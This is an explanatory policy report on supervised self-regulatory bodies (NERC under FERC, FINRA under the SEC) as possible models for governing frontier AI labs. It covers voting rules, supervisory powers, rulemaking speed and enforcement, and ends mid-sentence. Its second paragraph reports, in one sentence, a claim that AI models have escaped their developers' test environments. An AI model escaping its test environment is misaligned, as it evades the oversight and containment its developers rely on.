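# Supervised self-regulatory organizations such as NERC and FINRA as templates for AI

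## What a supervised self-regulatory organization is

A supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for an industry, is funded by compulsory charges on that industry, and is supervised by a government agency that can reject or override its actions. The two leading American examples are the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates broker-dealers, the firms that buy and sell securities for customers or on their own account. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises NERC, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA.

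In 2026 Google and others proposed an SRO for frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general models. Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that a lab that spends longer on safety releases its models later and loses customers, so only a rule that binds every lab at once will hold. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes a single "FINRA for AI" but grants that models have escaped their developers' test environments and that existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate the risks.

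### Four features

SRO oversight is compulsory. Thomas describes FINRA as the only registration open to a broker-dealer, while the Cato Institute calls participation practically indispensable for most of them. In electricity, federal law gives FERC jurisdiction over all "users, owners and operators" of the bulk-power system (roughly, the interconnected transmission network and the generation that keeps it stable), and NERC keeps a register of the companies that must comply. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) describes how the register works. NERC sorts companies by function, such as generator owner or transmission operator, and applies size thresholds to some of those functions. It can also register a company of any size if it reasonably considers the company material to reliability. A company that objects can appeal within NERC and then to FERC,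 but there have been only about 35 such appeals since 2007.

The scope of NERC's standards was contentious from the start. When NERC submitted its first standards, it proposed to cover transmission facilities at 100 kilovolts and above, with some exceptions. FERC wanted a wider definition. Municipalities protested that this would burden potentially hundreds of small entities with little or no effect on the grid, and FERC gave way, while holding that its own legal jurisdiction extends beyond NERC's definition. NERC's register has usually listed between 1,200 and 1,400 companies, but it recently passed 1,800 because FERC pressed for wind, solar and similar plants to be registered.

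Levies fund both FINRA and NERC, so neither depends on Congress to appropriate money. According to FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026), about two-thirds of its revenue comes from regulatory fees, which rise with a firm's gross revenue, trading volume and number of registered representatives. "Industry-funded" describes NERC less accurately, because its statute refers to charges "among end users", and households and businesses ultimately pay these through their electricity bills.

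The rules are binding, and breaking them is expensive. NERC's sanction guidelines allow penalties of up to $1,291,894 per violation per day. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and expulsion may end a broker-dealer's business because it can hardly trade without membership. FINRA expelled one firm and barred 187 individuals in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026).

The law tolerates this private power because a supervisor oversees it. A NERC standard has no force in the United States until FERC approves it, and with limited exceptions FINRA's rules need the SEC's approval too. FERC says it may also approve a NERC penalty, modify it, send it back or begin its own enforcement action. The supervisor can also act without waiting for a proposal. On July 16, 2026, according to National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers*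 (2026), FERC ordered NERC to file modified standards for data centres and similar loads by the end of the year, and to require the companies responsible for those loads to register. NERC already had a plan for large loads, but FERC wanted more certainty than NERC's voluntary timetable offered.

Removing the private body would leave direct regulation, in which an agency writes and enforces the rules with its own staff, on government pay scales. Thomas thinks this is a serious handicap in AI because the knowledge a regulator needs is either proprietary or held by people whom an agency would struggle to hire and keep.

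Without its supervisor, a self-regulatory organization would be an ordinary industry body with only the authority its members choose to give it. One such unsupervised body is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the American nuclear industry created after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. It works alongside a direct regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Frontier Model Forum coordinates risk management among its members but has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. Thomas says every major frontier lab except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to it in April 2026.

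### How electricity got its regulator

In 1962, without legal compulsion, utilities set up an informal committee to write voluntary "operating guides" for their increasingly interdependent transmission systems. The industry formed the National Electric Reliability Council in 1968, after the Great Northeast Blackout of 1965 and on the recommendation of the Federal Power Commission (FERC's predecessor). The Council developed reliability criteria from material its members submitted. It could enforce them only through peer pressure and each utility's interest in its neighbours' good behaviour.

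By the 1990s competition was coming to the industry, and this arrangement looked inadequate even to the Council. In December 1997 a panel it had convened recommended that the Council become a body with authority to enforce mandatory standards, under federal oversight and with independent governance. A Department of Energy task force reached similar conclusions. The Council redesigned itself within about a year, and First and Faugust note that it borrowed heavily from the SEC's model of self-regulation. In February 1999 its trustees approved draft legislation, which a broad industry coalition supported. Several bills in Congress included the text over the following years, but none became law.

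The blackout of August 14 and 15, 2003, cut power to more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada and caused about $10 billion in economic losses. Investigators found that violations of NERC's voluntary standards had contributed directly to the blackout. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act, adopting NERC's draft almost word for word. FERC certified NERC as the country's one "electric reliability organization" in 2006. It then approved an initial 83 mandatory standards out of the 107 NERC had proposed.

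Voluntary standards became binding only after a disaster, although the plan for making them binding had been ready for more than four years. First and Faugust, lawyers at FERC writing in their own names, credit the blackout with the political momentum that the earlier bills had lacked, though one case cannot show that Congress would never have acted otherwise. The case shows how useful a finished draft is when Congress suddenly wants to legislate. This draft came from the body that the law was about to empower.

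### How finance got its regulator

In finance, private bodies held disciplinary power from early on, and close supervision came later. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left the stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, with the SEC able to step in. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun behind the door, which he hoped it would never have to use. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended the arrangement to the over-the-counter market, where dealers trade directly with one another instead of on an exchange, and led to the creation of the National Association of Securities Dealers.

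Over time, gaps appeared between what these bodies did and what the markets needed, so in 1975 Congress made more of their rules and disciplinary actions subject to SEC approval or review and gave the SEC more power to change their rules itself. FINRA was formed in 2007, when the Association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

The Cato Institute calls this shift of authority from the private body to the agency "federalization" and predicts the same for any AI body with powers as broad as FINRA's. It concedes that some of the shift was justified, but worries that each new layer of approval and appeal brings back the delay that self-regulation was meant to avoid. Electricity is a poor test of the prediction because section 215 gave FERC strong powers from the start. Still, the data-centre order of July 2026 hardly fits Douglas's picture of a government that holds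 its powers in reserve.

### The two bodies compared

| | NERC | FINRA |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | FERC | SEC |
| Statute | Federal Power Act, section 215 (added 2005) | Securities Exchange Act of 1934, with the changes of 1938 and 1975 |
| Who must comply | More than 1,800 registered companies (2025) | About 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered persons |
| Budget, 2026 | Levy of about $114 million | Operating expenses of $1,224 million |
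| Staff | Low hundreds, plus the staff of six Regional Entities | 3,812 budgeted posts (2026) |
| Board | Independent trustees; the industry has a separate representatives' committee | 12 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive (June 2026) |

The NERC budget figure is an estimate of the levy alone. In comments on NERC's draft 2027 budget, the American Public Power Association, Large Public Power Council, and Transmission Access Policy Study Group (2026) give a planned levy of $153 million in 2029, after three yearly increases of 10.3 percent, which implies a 2026 levy of about $114 million. FINRA's budget is more than ten times as large, and Thomas notes that it nearly matches the SEC's. The difference in effort is smaller than the difference in budgets, because NERC delegates most auditing and enforcement to the Regional Entities, six separate organizations that each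 cover part of the grid and have their own budgets.

The boards also differ. NERC keeps the industry off its board and consults it through a committee. FINRA's board includes industry governors, but the by-law *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* requires that public governors outnumber them. Under FINRA's rules, a public governor must have no material business relationship with a broker-dealer or an SRO. This test concerns current ties, and the twelve public governors in June 2026 included a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler, a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley, and two former directors of the SEC division that oversees trading. They were presumably chosen because they understand the business, but they also share much of their background with the firms.

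### Incident response and capture

Incident response is the work that begins when something goes wrong or nearly does, such as an intrusion into a control system or a fault that spreads from one company's equipment to another's. It consists of five tasks.

- **Receive:** take in reports from the companies affected, and from anyone else who has noticed something.
- **Analyse:** work out what happened and whether others have the same weakness.
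- **Warn:** tell those others, often before the cause is certain.
- **Coordinate:** keep companies and agencies from working at cross purposes while the event lasts.
- **Learn:** turn the finding into changed practice or a new rule.

An incident centre is a standing unit that does this work. The electricity industry's incident centre for cyber and physical threats, the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), is part of NERC.

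Learning is the easiest of the five for an outsider to observe. FERC and NERC jointly investigate major disturbances, such as those caused by winter storms, and publish reports on the root causes and on gaps in the standards. The data-centre order shows how the process can stall. NERC had already documented several disturbances in which data centres caused or contributed to grid instability, but turning those findings into a binding rule was then taking so long that FERC imposed a deadline. Nothing in the order suggests that industry pressure caused the delay, and standards for a new kind of load may simply take time to write, but an outsider would find it hard to tell which explanation is right.

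That difficulty is typical of capture, in which an industry steers its regulator away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. Capture can happen without bribery or even bad faith, because a regulator depends on companies for its facts, recruits from them, and hears from them far more often than from the public. The resulting rules can be too weak, or they can be strict in ways that suit the largest firms and keep newcomers out. Thomas acknowledges both as known weaknesses of the SROs in finance, but reports that the SEC has repeatedly compared the model with alternatives and found that its expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh these weaknesses. The SEC was judging an arrangement that it runs, so its verdict deserves some discount. Thomas also defends the model on the grounds that companies lobby every kind of regulator, and that an SRO at least moves some of that influence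 into a formal public process.

This defence works better for rule-writing than for incident response. Critics can read a proposed rule, and the supervisor can reject it before it takes effect. Incident response is fast and partly confidential, and a supervisor cannot hold a public comment period on a warning that has to go out the same day. The company at the centre of an incident can also benefit from leniency at every stage, through a narrow definition of a reportable incident, an analysis that blames an outside attacker, a late or vague warning to competitors and customers, or a final recommendation instead of a rule. This leniency is harder to detect than a weak rule in a public rulebook, because a report that was never filed leaves almost no trace.

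Keeping the industry at a distance would make incident reporting worse. An incident centre depends on candid reports, which companies must often send before they know whether they are at fault, and an SRO can fine those same companies. If they expect every report to start an investigation, they will report less, or later, and with more help from their lawyers. Staff need close contact with the industry to get these reports and understand them, but such contact is also how regulators are usually captured.

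The problem would be worse in AI because the body would have so few members. Thomas expects perhaps a dozen, compared with FINRA's thousands, and thinks each would have far more influence, but that the public and the supervisor would have far fewer companies to watch. For incident response, the small number is mostly a disadvantage. A warning that leaves out a company's name may still identify it, and each company's fees could make up a large part of the budget of the centre that decides what the warning says.

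## How the rules are written and approved

NERC and FINRA both need a federal agency to approve their rules, but they prepare those rules differently. NERC puts each proposed standard to an industry vote, and its board normally acts on the standard only after the vote passes. FINRA's board of governors decides what to propose without a vote by members, and the SEC then has a fixed time to respond.

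### From an incident to a draft standard

By early December 2026, NERC's new standards for data centres had reached the last stage of approval, FERC's review. A clear warning had come on July 10, 2024, when a fault on a transmission line caused data centres to drop off the grid. About 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared at once, and most of it did not return for hours, according to the law firm Steptoe. A sudden loss of demand can raise the voltage enough to disconnect nearby power plants, and the disturbance can then spread. NERC's standards did not bind the data centres, because NERC had almost always regulated the owners and operators of generation and transmission rather than their customers.

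NERC launched a task force on large loads in August 2024. POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026) reports that the task force published its first white paper in July 2025, and that in September NERC issued an alert directing registered companies to assess how prepared the industry was. None of these steps was yet formal rule-writing.

A standard formally begins with a Standard Authorization Request, a proposal to create, revise or retire a standard. Anyone may submit one. NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), a white paper from a task force that NERC's board had asked to overhaul the process, describes the steps. A request for a new standard should come with a technical justification covering costs, benefits and alternatives. The Standards Committee, an industry committee that manages the work, can accept the request, return it for more work, reject it for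 good cause, or wait for further technical advice. If it accepts, it posts the request for 30 days of comment and appoints a drafting team, which relies on industry volunteers. The team may revise and repost the request several times before the committee authorises it to draft anything.

The data-centre request, dated February 20, 2026, was for a standard limited to "essential actions", with more to follow in a second phase in 2027. The committee authorised the request on March 18, and comments ran through April.

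NERC dealt separately with who must comply. On April 1 it published draft registration criteria for "computational load entities", the companies responsible for data centres, cryptocurrency mines and similar loads. According to Steptoe, the draft covered sites with a connection of 60 kilovolts or more and at least 20 megawatts of demand, including at least 1 megawatt from information technology equipment. Registration criteria are part of NERC's Rules of Procedure, which NERC changes through public comment, a board decision and FERC's approval. The industry does not vote on these changes, although it does vote on the standards that registered companies must follow.

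By October the threshold was higher. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reported that the proposed standards would apply to computational loads of 50 megawatts or more, connected at 100 kilovolts or above. A 30-megawatt site would have had to register under the April draft but would not be subject to the standards. It is unclear from the two thresholds alone whether the change reflects better evidence about which sites endanger the grid or pressure from companies that own smaller ones.

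### How NERC counts the votes

When the drafting team finishes a draft, NERC posts it for at least 45 days of formal comment. In the first 30 days, NERC forms a ballot pool from the Registered Ballot Body, a standing list of companies and other interested parties that have signed up to vote. The pool votes in the last 10 days. If the draft fails, the team usually revises it and starts another round of comment and voting, which can happen several times. Once the team has made a good-faith effort to resolve objections and has stopped making substantive changes, NERC holds a final ballot in which every earlier vote stands unless the voter changes it. The team can skip the final ballot if the previous one reached 85 percent approval and the team has met its other obligations.

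Voters belong to ten segments:

1. transmission owners
2. regional grid operators
3. companies that supply electricity to customers
4. utilities that depend on other companies' transmission lines
5. generators
6. brokers and marketers
7. large users
8. small users
9. government bodies
10. regional reliability organizations

A ballot is valid if at least 75 percent of the pool responds, and an abstention counts as a response. Approval requires two-thirds of the weighted vote.

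The weighting exists because the segments differ greatly in size. NERC first works out the share of "yes" votes within each segment. It leaves out abstentions, and it also leaves out any "no" vote that comes without a comment, so an opponent has to give reasons to have any effect on the result. A segment with ten or more counted votes has a weight of 1. In a smaller segment each voter contributes a tenth of that, so four voters together have a weight of 0.4. For a segment with *n* counted votes, of which *y* are "yes":

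weight *w* = the smaller of 1 and *n*/10

approval = sum of (*w* × *y*/*n*) ÷ sum of *w*

Suppose that a standard has only three groups of voters.

| Group | Yes votes | Votes counted | Share voting yes | Weight | Weighted yes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Owners | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Users | 36 | 40 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Others | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Total | 42 | 54 | | 2.4 | 1.50 |

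Without weighting, 42 of 54 voters, or 78 percent, approve the standard. The weighted result is 1.50 divided by 2.4, or 62.5 percent, so the standard fails. Eight owners have blocked it even though almost all the other voters approved it.

The rule is slightly ambiguous. In NERC's white paper, the last step is to divide by the number of segments voting, which here would give 1.50 divided by 3, or 50 percent. NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024) instead divides by the reduced total of the weights, as in the table. The standard fails either way, but the difference could decide a closer ballot. The 2024 document also includes a hypothetical standard that fails despite about 83 percent weighted approval, because only 177 of the 275 members of the pool returned a ballot.

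With ten segments of full weight, no single segment could do what the owners do in the example, because even a unanimous "no" from one segment removes only a tenth of the total. This was intentional, as NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023), in a version then awaiting approval, included the principle that no single interest category should be able to defeat a matter.

However, a company and its affiliates together get one vote in every segment for which they qualify. A large utility that owns transmission lines and power plants, supplies customers and trades electricity can therefore vote in four segments. If such utilities filled all four, they would hold 40 percent of the voting weight and could block a standard whenever more than five-sixths of them opposed it. Several respondents to a survey by the reform task force complained that these utilities can already dominate the process.

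The white paper reports that both segments for electricity users are chronically short of voters and that four of the ten segments have never reached their full weight. Membership of the Registered Ballot Body fell by 15 percent between 2017 and 2024, and only a small share of eligible companies belong. Some members apparently vote "no" because they have not read the draft. The data-centre standards exposed the shortage of user votes in a new way. Data centres would naturally vote with the large users, while utilities fill most of the segments with more voters. Unless many data-centre companies joined, the utilities that supply them had most of the say over their obligations.

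The formula would also do little for an industry with very few companies. If every segment has fewer than ten voters, the weights cancel out and each voter counts equally. In a body of twelve AI developers, any five could then block a rule.

### When the industry votes no

If a ballot pool rejects a standard, the Standards Committee may keep trying, refer the problem to a technical committee or to whoever requested the standard, or give up. Giving up is difficult when FERC has ordered the standard, so section 321 of the Rules of Procedure gives NERC's board a special power for that case. The board can send the draft back for a public technical conference and one more ballot within 45 days. If the new vote falls short of two-thirds but reaches 60 percent, the board may still consider the standard after further public comment. If the process still yields no acceptable text, the board can order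 a draft and send it to FERC without the industry's approval.

The board left this power unused for more than a decade, then used it twice in 2024, the second time for cold-weather standards. The first case concerned wind farms, solar plants and batteries, which connect to the grid through electronic inverters and sometimes disconnect during a disturbance when they should stay connected. FERC ordered NERC in October 2023 to write standards for them, with the first group due in November 2024. The central standard kept failing its ballots, so the board used its power in August 2024. NERC held the conference in September, and the standard passed the repeat ballot. NERC filed it on time, and FERC approved it in July 2025.

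So the industry can veto a standard by ballot only when no FERC order requires it. Since late 2023, section 322 has given the board a second power, to direct that a standard be developed on its own initiative. Before then, the board had much less leverage over a problem that FERC had not yet taken up. Both powers depend on independent trustees who are willing to use them against the industry's expressed wishes.

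NERC has also tried to speed up the ordinary process. In 2023 it dropped the requirement that the American National Standards Institute accredit its procedures, and it allowed shorter comment periods in later rounds. Its staff found that the changes saved only a modest amount of time. A working group had proposed that requests already vetted by NERC's technical committee automatically get a lighter comment procedure, but stakeholders did not support it. NERC instead clarified the Standards Committee's discretion, which proved counterproductive, as staff then saw more such requests go through the longer procedure than before.

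In July 2025 the task force put forward more radical options. One would replace the large ballot pool with 22 representatives, two from each of eleven sectors, who would publish a written reason for every vote. Their ballot would be only advisory for standards that FERC had ordered or that the board considered urgent. Another would abolish the industry ballot and rely on public notice and comment, the method FERC uses for its own rules. The task force acknowledged that without a ballot NERC would know less about how much support a standard had, and that opponents might challenge it later in the approval process. Many respondents to its survey wanted to keep the two-thirds threshold as protection against poorly supported standards.

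The board accepted the task force's final recommendations in February 2026. Mitchell (2026), chief of staff at one of NERC's six Regional Entities, describes them in *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* as a twice-yearly ranking of proposed standards, pools of industry experts, streamlined ballots and an expedited path for urgent projects. NERC took informal comments on the necessary rule changes from May 18 to June 17, while work on the data-centre standards was under way. Those standards still went through a final ballot, and Patel (2026) reported in *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* that they had passed by mid-October.

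### What FERC may and may not do

After a successful ballot, NERC's board decides whether to adopt the standard. If it does, NERC files the standard with FERC. Under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, FERC may approve a standard that is just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise on the standard's content but may not defer to NERC on its effect on competition, presumably because an industry body is least trustworthy where a rule could favour some of its members over others.

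If FERC disapproves of any part of a standard, it must remand the standard to NERC for further consideration because it cannot correct the text itself. This limit also matters in constitutional disputes over private regulators.

FERC makes up for this with its power under Section 215(d)(5) to direct NERC to submit a new or modified standard on "a specific matter", and FERC's regulations allow it to set a deadline. FERC can also approve a standard and order changes to it at the same time, so that a usable rule takes effect while NERC works on a better one. It did something similar in March 2026, according to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*. FERC approved 11 updated cybersecurity standards that give utilities more freedom in how they protect their systems, and it directed NERC to oversee how consistently they use that freedom.

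The data-centre order of July 2026 shows how much of the standards' content this power leaves to NERC. FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) set no size threshold or technical requirements and left open whether NERC should write one standard or several. FERC also allowed NERC to proceed in phases and asked for a plan for the second phase by March 1, 2027.

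NERC itself had proposed the end-of-year deadline in a letter of March 20, and FERC made it binding without moving it earlier. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said at the commission's meeting that the schedule was "not optional".

The order may also be FERC's first attempt to consider direct obligations for a category of electricity consumers, according to National Law Review. Congress included "users" of the grid in the 2005 statute, which made it broad enough to reach a kind of company that hardly anyone had in mind at the time. For AI, where the companies and products that matter could change within a few years, broad jurisdiction like this may be more useful than a precise list of who is covered.

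NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November 2026, ahead of the deadline, as Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. It was still a proposal in early December. Section 215 sets no deadline for FERC's decision.

### A FINRA rule under section 19

In finance, section 19 of the Securities Exchange Act governs how FINRA submits rules to the SEC, but FINRA has considerable freedom before that stage. Its staff develop a proposal and consult advisory committees that include people from the industry. FINRA often publishes the idea in a "regulatory notice" for comment before its board of governors authorises a filing. FINRA's by-laws allow the board to adopt rules without the members' approval.

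Rule 4111, for example, lets FINRA require firms with a long record of misconduct to set money aside in a restricted account. FINRA had found that a small number of firms employed many brokers with disciplinary histories, and that customers who won claims against such firms sometimes could not collect. It published the proposed rule for comment in May 2019 and filed it with the SEC in November 2020.

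The SEC then publishes the proposal and invites comments. By statute, it must approve the rule, disapprove it, or begin proceedings to decide whether to disapprove it within 45 days of publication, and it can extend this period by another 45 days. If it begins proceedings, it must reach a decision within 180 days of publication, or 240 days with an extension. If the SEC misses its deadline, the law treats the rule as approved.

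The SEC must approve a proposed rule if it finds the rule consistent with the Exchange Act, and must disapprove it otherwise. But FINRA can amend its proposal while the SEC considers it, often in response to public comments or the SEC's own concerns. The SEC used almost all of the 240 days before approving Rule 4111 in July 2021. The rule took effect on January 1, 2022.

A FINRA rule takes effect as soon as it is filed, without waiting for SEC approval, if it interprets an existing rule, changes a fee, or concerns only FINRA's own administration. SEC regulations add uncontroversial changes to this list, though these normally become operative only 30 days after filing. The SEC has 60 days to suspend any of these rules and start a full review. In 2020 FINRA used this route to allow disciplinary hearings by video during the pandemic.

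Fee changes are an odd fit for this group. Fees are one of the areas where a regulator's interests most obviously conflict with those of its members, but FINRA can start charging a fee before the SEC has reviewed the amount. One reason is that exchanges and FINRA change their fees often. The same shortcut would be riskier in an AI body with a dozen members, where a change in the fee formula could shift a large sum from one company to another.

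The SEC also has a power that FERC lacks. Under section 19(c), it may "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules by issuing its own rule after public notice and comment. It has rarely used this power. In 1980 it stopped the stock exchanges from enforcing some of their restrictions on trading listed shares elsewhere. In 1988 it adopted a rule that barred exchanges from listing companies that reduced the voting rights of existing shareholders. A federal appeals court struck down that rule two years later, holding that the SEC had regulated corporate governance, which Congress had not authorized it to do.

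The SEC seldom uses its power to write FINRA's rules itself, but that power can still affect what FINRA proposes, because FINRA knows the SEC may write the text if it refuses to act. FERC's threat is weaker because it can repeatedly reject NERC's drafts but cannot write a standard itself. Congress did give FERC a strong substitute, the power to order NERC to produce a standard by a fixed date, and in recent years FERC has used it on matters central to the grid.

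### Whether this is faster than an agency

Supporters of self-regulation often claim that it is quicker than government. NERC's white paper claims more narrowly that regulators approve NERC's standards faster than other kinds of regulation, and that few companies challenge a standard once it has been submitted. It credits this to the industry's involvement in drafting them. The explanation is plausible, but the claim covers only the end of the process, after the industry may have spent a year or more reaching agreement.

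The data-centre case is the best evidence in NERC's favour. NERC went from the request to a filing with FERC in about nine months, and the work involved a kind of company it had never regulated. However, the filing came about 28 months after the loss of 1,500 megawatts in July 2024, and FERC had yet to approve anything. NERC was also under close federal attention during most of the formal work. The Secretary of Energy had directed FERC in October 2025 to consider reforms for connecting large loads, and FERC's order followed in July.

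The inverter standard took longer, about 21 months from FERC's order in October 2023 to its approval of the standard. NERC met its filing deadline only because its board intervened after failed ballots. FERC, the supervisor, can also be slow. It approved the 11 cybersecurity standards in March 2026, and the docket number, RM24-8, indicates that the case opened in 2024, so FERC's review alone lasted more than a year.

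The SEC also writes rules for broker-dealers directly, so its speed can be roughly compared with FINRA's. In April 2018 the SEC proposed Regulation Best Interest, which requires brokers to put a retail customer's interests ahead of their own when they recommend an investment. It adopted the rule in June 2019, and firms had to comply by June 30, 2020, about 26 months after the proposal. FINRA's Rule 4111 took about 32 months from first publication to its effective date, although it affected far fewer firms.

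The agency was faster on those figures, but the choice of starting points favors it. SEC staff had recommended a new standard of conduct for brokers in January 2011, and the commission waited seven years to propose one. If that time counts, the agency was much slower. NERC's record similarly looks good when measured from the date of the request but poor when measured from the date of the incident. The delay that matters to the public begins when someone first has good evidence of a danger, and by that measure both kinds of regulator have taken years.

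These cases are too few to show whether self-regulation is generally faster, and the rules differ too much in difficulty for an average to be useful. They do give some reason to doubt that private status makes rulemaking faster. An SRO with a federal supervisor must complete both its own process and the supervisor's, while an agency has only one. NERC moved quickly when it had already studied the problem and faced a firm deadline, and slowly when its voters disagreed. FINRA's clearest advantage is for minor or procedural changes that take effect on filing. Agencies have an equivalent for emergencies, since federal law lets them skip the usual notice and comment when they have good cause.

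For a fast-moving technology, statutory deadlines may matter as much as who writes the rules. An AI law could combine FERC's power to order a rule by a fixed date with the SEC's obligation to answer a filing within months. It could also allow temporary rules that expire unless the supervisor confirms them, so that the response to a serious incident need not wait for industry consensus. Even a temporary rule would be too slow for the first days of an incident. NERC can issue an alert faster than a standard, and it issued a Level 3 alert on data centres in May 2026, about five months before the new standards passed their final ballot.

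## How members are examined and punished

NERC and FINRA both inspect companies routinely and settle most of the cases that result. FINRA's strongest sanction is to force a firm out of the business, but NERC cannot disconnect a utility whose customers need electricity.

### How NERC handles a violation

According to FERC, the six Regional Entities audit and spot-check companies and investigate disturbances. At least once every three years, they audit the companies that operate transmission systems or balance supply and demand. The timing for other companies depends on the risk they pose. In NERC's early years, auditors applied the same checklist to small and large companies, but they now concentrate on the standards that matter most for each company.

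Companies also report their own violations, which can reduce the penalty. These reports go to enforcement staff, whereas threat reports go to the E-ISAC, which NERC keeps separate from enforcement.

The Regional Entity then judges whether the violation posed a minimal, moderate or serious risk to the grid. It can treat a minimal-risk violation as a "compliance exception", in which the company fixes the problem and pays no fine, and the Regional Entity records the violation. A similar procedure called Find, Fix, Track and Report also covers some moderate-risk violations. Some companies may log minimal-risk violations instead of reporting each one separately, but only after a formal review of the internal controls they use to catch mistakes.

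NERC adopted this system because the original one produced too much paperwork. First and Faugust describe how even a trivial violation with no fine once required a settlement agreement, a formal plan for fixing the problem, and proof that the company had carried it out. NERC recorded more than 1,200 violations in 2008, and a backlog built up. In October 2009 it sent FERC 564 proposed penalties against 140 companies in a single filing. Of these, 541 were for zero dollars, and the other 23 totaled $91,000.

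FERC accepted lighter paperwork but insisted on seeing every violation. In 2015 it rejected NERC's plan to keep compliance exceptions out of public view, and in 2017 it refused to let NERC stop publishing those that companies had logged themselves. In 2022 it rejected a proposal to replace monthly reports on compliance exceptions with periodic sampling. NERC had argued that publishing trivial cases wasted effort and distracted from serious ones. FERC replied that the published cases educate the industry, and that the 2022 proposal would have removed much of NERC's enforcement from FERC's review. NERC's requests may not have been a sign of capture, since the backlog was real, but each would have made leniency harder to detect.

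FERC has had more trouble finding out whether the system makes the grid more reliable. In 2014 it said the direct benefit of Find, Fix, Track and Report was "difficult to gauge", and in 2024 it was still ordering NERC to develop objective measures of its enforcement work.

For a formal penalty, the Regional Entity normally negotiates a settlement with the company. After reviewing the settlement, NERC files a notice of penalty with FERC that sets out the facts, the standard violated and the sanction. The penalty takes effect after 30 days unless the company asks FERC to review it or FERC decides to do so itself. Contested cases are rare. Of the 1,025 violations NERC published in short-form notices between 2011 and 2020, only 44 had no settlement. FERC looks over each month's notices informally, but First and Faugust found only one case in which it had reviewed the whole record afresh, and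 it upheld the $52,000 penalty. FERC's power of review probably has most of its effect earlier, when NERC and the Regional Entities prepare a settlement they know FERC could reject.

The maximum penalty is $1,584,648 per violation per day, according to eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment*. FERC adjusts this limit for inflation, and the $1,291,894 in NERC's sanction guidelines appears to be an older value. In theory, a single violation that lasted a year could cost $578 million. Actual penalties are far smaller, partly because the law requires them to be reasonably related to the seriousness of the violation and to reflect the company's efforts to fix it.

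FERC can also investigate and penalise a company without waiting for NERC to propose anything. After a blackout in Florida in February 2008, FERC's enforcement staff investigated together with NERC, and Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million. After a blackout in Arizona and southern California in 2011, the companies under investigation included the Western Electricity Coordinating Council, which was both a Regional Entity and the coordinator of the western grid's operations. The Council's own enforcement staff could hardly have been left to handle that case. The Council settled for $16 million in 2015.

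### A $10 million penalty without a name

In January 2019 NERC filed a $10 million settlement with a large utility group over 127 violations of its critical infrastructure protection standards, which cover cybersecurity and the physical security of important equipment. It was NERC's largest cyber penalty at the time. NERC rated 13 of the violations as serious risks, 62 as moderate and 52 as minimal, but concluded that together they posed a serious risk to the grid. It attributed many of them to uninvolved managers and poor communication between business units.

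The public version of the filing did not name the company, but press reports soon identified it as Duke Energy, which had revenue of about $24.5 billion in 2018. If the reports were right, the fine equalled less than four hours' revenue. A fine of that size might embarrass a company if it were publicly named, but the money alone would hardly deter it.

NERC publishes the names of most other violators, but FERC's rules make an exception where publicity could endanger the security of the grid. NERC had relied on that exception for years in cyber cases. After the 2019 penalty, requests for names under the Freedom of Information Act multiplied, and FERC released some of the names. In August 2019 the staffs of FERC and NERC proposed to publish each violator's name, the standards it had violated and the size of the penalty, while keeping the technical details confidential. After receiving comments,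 they decided on greater secrecy instead, and since September 2020 NERC has filed cyber penalties entirely in confidence, so the public does not learn even their size.

Supporters of secrecy argued that naming a violator helps attackers find targets. Even if the company has fixed the faults, a long list of violations suggests that its security may be weak in other ways, and an attacker could combine the name with other public information. Companies might also report their own violations less candidly if a report could lead to bad publicity.

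Consumer advocates replied that customers, shareholders and state regulators cannot hold a company to account for violations they don't know about. For example, a state regulator deciding how much a utility may charge customers for new security equipment has good reason to ask whether the utility neglected security before.

The argument for secrecy is strongest before a company has fixed the weakness. Publishing names after a delay of a few years would keep much of the protection and restore some of the deterrent. The current policy also prevents outsiders from comparing how NERC treats different companies, so they have to trust FERC to notice if large utilities receive light penalties.

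### How FINRA handles a case

FINRA examines firms on a cycle that depends on risk, and counted 970 such examinations in 2025. It recently moved some firms from a four-year cycle to a six-year one, according to the *FINRA Progress Report* (2026) by Ascent, which sells compliance software. A complaint or a suspicious trading pattern can also lead to a "cause" examination or an investigation. FINRA counted more than 6,500 of these in 2025, including some still open at year's end. Firms must also report many of their own violations within 30 days of concluding that they occurred.

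FINRA's main investigative power is Rule 8210, which lets its staff demand, without a court order, documents, information and testimony from member firms and the people who work for them. FINRA can bar someone who refuses to answer. Thomas notes that people under investigation lack the Fifth Amendment protection against self-incrimination that they would have in a government case. The rule does not reach outsiders, such as customers or independent software suppliers, who never agreed to follow FINRA's rules.

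If the staff find evidence of a violation that deserves formal discipline, the case normally goes through these steps:
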